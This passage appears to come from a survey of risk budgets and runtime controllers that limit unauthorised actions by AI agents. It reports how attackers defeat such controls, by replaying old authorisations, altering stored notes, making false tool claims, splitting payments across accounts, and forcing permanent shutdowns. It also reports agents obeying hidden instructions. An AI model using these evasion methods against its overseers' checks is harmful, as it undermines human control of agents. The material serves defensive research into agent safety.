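The part of the bound that comes from the rules needs no model and holds even if the reviewer helps the attacker. The rest depends entirely on δ. The total rises to 24 at δ = 0.1 and to 204 at δ = 0.01. Operators can rely less on the reviewer and more on the rules by defining the agent's permitted scope more narrowly, so that more unwanted actions break a rule.

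The assumption about δ is hard to establish by testing because it is a history-conditional guarantee. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variants of an attack that differed in how much they gave away, how far apart the attempts were and how the attacker delivered them. In the worst case, LoopHarness countered 50.8% of attempts, or 39.2% when the reviewing model had the same role as the agent's model, though none of the attacks achieved its final goal. These figures do not estimate δ, because most attempts may have broken rules that software could check. Testing 18 variants also cannot rule out a method that the reviewer never notices, which would make δ zero and remove that part of the bound.

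The bound also limits only the average, so a single run can exceed it. With the same numbers, the chance of ten or more actions that break no rule is at most 6.25%. The bound ignores how much harm each action does, so eight mistaken emails count the same as eight emptied bank accounts. Limiting the average to eight gives little assurance where one unauthorised action would be a catastrophe.

### Tests built around the controller's rules

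Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness on 200 simulated tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection of safety tests for agents. Each task appeared in five kinds of attack, for a total of 1,000 attacks on each system. Each attack used a rejected task that returned with an old authorisation, stored notes altered during a crash, a false claim about what the agent's tools had done, a risky task after a waiting period, or a finished task submitted again. Nothing in the task itself looked suspicious, and each attack had a harmless counterpart that used the same task and differed only in the surrounding record.

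| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless target tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Safeguards that restart in each iteration | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a decaying risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a reviewer of the agent's final response | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| The same, with an audit after the loop ends | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

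The two percentages are almost equal in the first five rows. These systems carried out nearly every task they could, whether the surrounding record was harmless or not. The reviewer in the fourth row blocked about a tenth of each kind, which suggests it did not usefully distinguish between them.

The comparison is therefore a narrow test of resistance to attackers. Each kind of attack violates a rule that LoopHarness has a component to enforce, and the other systems mostly lacked the records needed to enforce it. When the researchers removed the matching component, between 96% and 97.5% of those attacks succeeded, compared with at most 0.5% with it in place. Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the controller's rules, not an estimate of how it would do against new attacks. They used only one random seed and one choice of models, so the experiment does not show how much either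 affects the results.

A different experiment used attacks that left evidence within a single iteration, on tasks not used to tune the system. When the safeguards restarted at each iteration, attackers succeeded in 2.9% of five-iteration runs, 6.2% of ten-iteration runs and 6.2% of 20-iteration runs. If every five iterations had carried the same independent risk, the figure for 20 iterations would have been about 11%. In the longest runs, all successes came in the third and eighth iterations, probably because of when the scripted attacks arrived. As with repeated prompt injections, a longer run adds risk only if it gives the attacker new chances.

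LoopHarness had no failures in the 485 attacks at each length. But those attacks came from only 97 starting tasks, and variants of one task may succeed or fail together. If we count tasks instead of attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for attacks of this kind.

### Attacks that aim to stop the agent

A risk record that never resets is a new target for attackers. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker whose only goal was to make the risk score permanent, whether or not any harmful action followed. The agent completed all of its tasks in 0% of episodes with LoopHarness and in 100% with safeguards that restart in each iteration. LoopHarness's escalation rate, which counted stops by the budget controller or the memory check, was also 0%, so an operator who relied on those stops as a warning would not have known that the agent was stuck.

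Such an attack may take very little effort. A forged origin is one of the violations that make the score permanent, so anyone who can post in a channel that the agent reads may be able to trigger this violation, even if the agent rejects the task. As the score rises, LoopHarness also withdraws permissions step by step, down to read-only access. It returns them only if the score falls, which a permanent score cannot do.

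LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the record. Wu and colleagues suggest letting an authorised person clear a specific restriction, rather than letting restrictions expire with time. They also warn that a system that stops and asks for help is only as safe as the people who answer. If clearing a stop takes an hour and an attacker needs another hour to cause the next one, the agent is idle half the time. Operators may respond by approving restarts without investigating. If each restart begins a new run with a full budget, and the limit is eight expected unauthorised actions per run, ten runs allow an expected 80.

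Part of the solution is to divide the budget so that one attack cannot use it all. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk losing $250,000 a day. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy at once. With limits only on individual orders, possible losses exceeded the daily limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents, the average was 48 times the limit. A shared budget that charged each order before the agent placed it kept losses within the limit in every run.

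However, after a burst of orders used up the budget, ordinary purchases had to wait for a new one. A rogue workflow could cause the same shortage on purpose, leaving an innocent workflow with 48% of its normal activity. Limiting any one workflow to 60% of the total budget raised this to 89%. Allowing a fixed number of exceptions restored activity to 93% after a burst, but added $75,000 of risk that someone had explicitly approved. The number of exceptions has to be limited, or an attacker could flood the approver with requests.

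Mohammadi also tested budgets that refill, and an attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods got 72% of it through. A single budget covering all three periods either blocked ordinary work or had no effect, depending on its size. Apple's daily privacy budgets raise the same problem. But some transactions are reversible, so an operator of purchasing agents, unlike Apple, can restore the budget a cancelled order used without erasing the record of any remaining risk.

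### Charging for a risk before taking it

LoopHarness counts a suspect action after it has happened, so its bound allows up to m − 1 actions beyond the budget. A system can avoid this overshoot by counting the risk before each action, but it then needs a reliable estimate of that risk.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) does this for agents that create other agents. A coding agent might create several helpers to look for a bug, and those helpers might create more. As long as they work on an isolated copy, they cannot cause the harm in question and use none of the risk budget. When one of them asks to do something irreversible, such as installing its fix on a live system, a separate controller must approve the request and deduct its risk from the budget.

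The charge for an action must be at least the probability that the action causes a catastrophe, given everything known before the approval. If the charges never add up to more than the budget, the chance of any catastrophe is at most the budget by the union bound, however many helpers the agents create and even if their failures are related. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per action, the controller can approve five actions. If the system instead charged 1% for each helper, the agents could create only five. In Wang's simulation, where one helper's proposal was eventually carried out, charging for the approved action instead of for each helper made it worthwhile to create 14 helpers rather than five and raised the average value of the result by about 6%.

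The condition "given everything known before the approval" is essential. Suppose half of all proposals are harmless and the other half have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that assigns every proposal a risk of 1% is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to forward the difficult cases, and these are the dangerous ones, the true risk of an approved action is 2% and the budget accounts for only half of it. The agent's selection of cases is enough to break the average-case guarantee, even without an attacker.

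Wang also shows why a low failure rate per agent may not keep the overall risk low when agents can authorise others. Suppose each authorised agent authorises R more on average, and each agent independently has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The next table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in the resulting tree of agents if nothing limits the tree's size.

| Average number of further agents authorised, R | Chance of any catastrophe |
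|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

Making each agent 500 times safer lowers the total risk by about the same factor at R = 0.6, but only from 51.9% to 51.1% at R = 1.4. About 51.1% of trees at R = 1.4 never stop growing, and a tree that grows forever will eventually contain a failure, however rare failures are. Real systems cannot grow without limit, so the result is a warning about large trees, not a forecast. A fixed budget works for any R because it runs out. Wang tested the idea only in simulations and does not explain how to get valid risk estimates.

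A shared budget can fail to limit the total risk if the amount subtracted after each step depends on the outcome instead of the risk. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling several possible outputs before each step and giving each one a risk score. The method allows the step only if a weighted average of the worst scores fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise the agent goes back and tries another action, and after repeated failures it gives a safe standard response and stops. But once the agent has taken a step, the method subtracts only the score of the output that occurred.

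Suppose a step scores 0 in 99% of cases and 60 in the other 1%. The average over the worst 5% of cases is 12, which fits within a budget of 20. (Pan and colleagues give the very worst cases extra weight, so their figure would be somewhat higher.) If the step scores 0, the full budget remains and the agent can take the same gamble again. After 69 such steps, there is a 50% chance that at least one has scored 60, three times the budget. Under Wang's rule, each step would have used up part of the budget, whatever its score.

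The method still helped in practice. With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 42% of the time with the full method and 74% without the budget, while performance on harmless tasks hardly changed. Direct attacks on the four main models succeeded 40% to 48% of the time with the full method, compared with 73% to nearly 100% without the budget. Even with the budget, an attacker who can try a few times would have a good chance of succeeding. Raising the budget made the agents more useful but let more attacks through.

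### What each action should cost

A budget that covers very different kinds of actions also needs a price for each action. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows this pricing from insurance. An action's price is the risk it adds compared with a harmless alternative that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Otherwise, an operator could lower the price by choosing a risky alternative for comparison.

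Chen also shows how to keep an agent from saving money by splitting an action into parts. Let E be the total exposure so far, for example the amount of money the agent has paid out, and let Φ(E) be the total price for that exposure. An action that adds an amount x costs

Φ(E + x) − Φ(E).

If Φ(E) = E² and E starts at 0, one payment of 10 raises Φ by 100. Ten payments of 1 raise it by 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also adds up to 100 because the intermediate terms cancel. A system that scored each payment separately would count only 10 in total.

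The cancellation works only while every payment counts toward the same E. An agent that makes the ten payments from ten accounts, each starting at zero, again pays 10 instead of 100. Chen therefore recommends combining accounts under common control and tracking exposure over rolling periods. As with harmful tasks split across several accounts, the guarantee depends on how well the operator can recognise who controls the accounts.

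*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), a companion paper, describes software that sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. Reading data, adding records and making small payments are free because the contract approves them in advance. This is practical, but a long series of payments just below the limit is also free under the class rules, so an operator would need to cap their total as well. In tests with three language models and a real database, the system prevented all losses when the budget was low. The models differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal, so the same budget might last much longer with one model than with another.

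Mohammadi's simulation shows how much depends on the amount charged to the budget for each order. The charge allowed for a 95th-percentile loss, assuming the company could usually recover about three-quarters of an order's value. When the event that triggered the orders also cut the recoverable share to a quarter, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the recorded charges stayed within the budget. Charging half the correct amount led to excess losses in 32% of runs. Charging four times the correct amount kept losses down but let through only 5% of the proposed spending. Overcharging is easier to correct than undercharging because people notice when their orders stop going through.

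Public records of how agents behave gave Mohammadi reason to expect shared causes behind their actions. When different agents came across the same hidden instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same external action. Adding up the risk of each action separately treats these actions as unrelated when they are one event repeated many times.

### Keeping enough in reserve to stop safely

All these budgets depend on being able to stop safely, or at least with little harm, which is often impossible. A car at full speed cannot just stop acting, and an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The defender then has to reserve part of the budget for reaching a safe stopping point.

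Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a rule of this kind for robots that learn by trial and error. The robot has a cautious fallback policy that is known to be safe but does not perform very well. Before each new action, it calculates

harm so far + worst plausible harm from taking this action and then switching to the fallback.

If the sum is below the total allowed, the robot may take the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback at once.

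For example, suppose the limit on total harm is 10 and the harm so far is 6. An action that causes a harm of 1 fits within the remaining 4. But if it leaves the car going so fast that the fallback of slowing down safely could cause a further 4, the total could reach 11, so the rule forbids it. The rule permits an action that causes a harm of 2 if the fallback could then add only 1, because the total would be at most 9, even though the immediate harm is greater.

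Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a robot that follows this rule keeps its expected total harm within the limit in every episode of learning. They tested the rule on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car stayed within its limit throughout five repetitions of the experiment, and by the end it earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy it started with.

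The proof needs a fallback that is safe under every plausible model of the surroundings, and a reliable measure of how uncertain the robot's predictions are. It also assumes that disturbances are random, whereas an attacker could choose them. Finally, it gives less weight to later harm. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, harm after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so the proof guarantees little about the total unweighted harm over a long run.

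For an agent loop, the rule would mean starting a task only if the remaining budget also covers the risk of finishing or undoing it. Deliberate shutdowns would then do less damage, because an attacker who used up the rest of the budget could not leave the agent stuck in the middle of a task. The rule would not help with actions that can't be undone. Once an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person, no fallback can retrieve it, so the budget has to cover all the possible harm before the agent sends anything.
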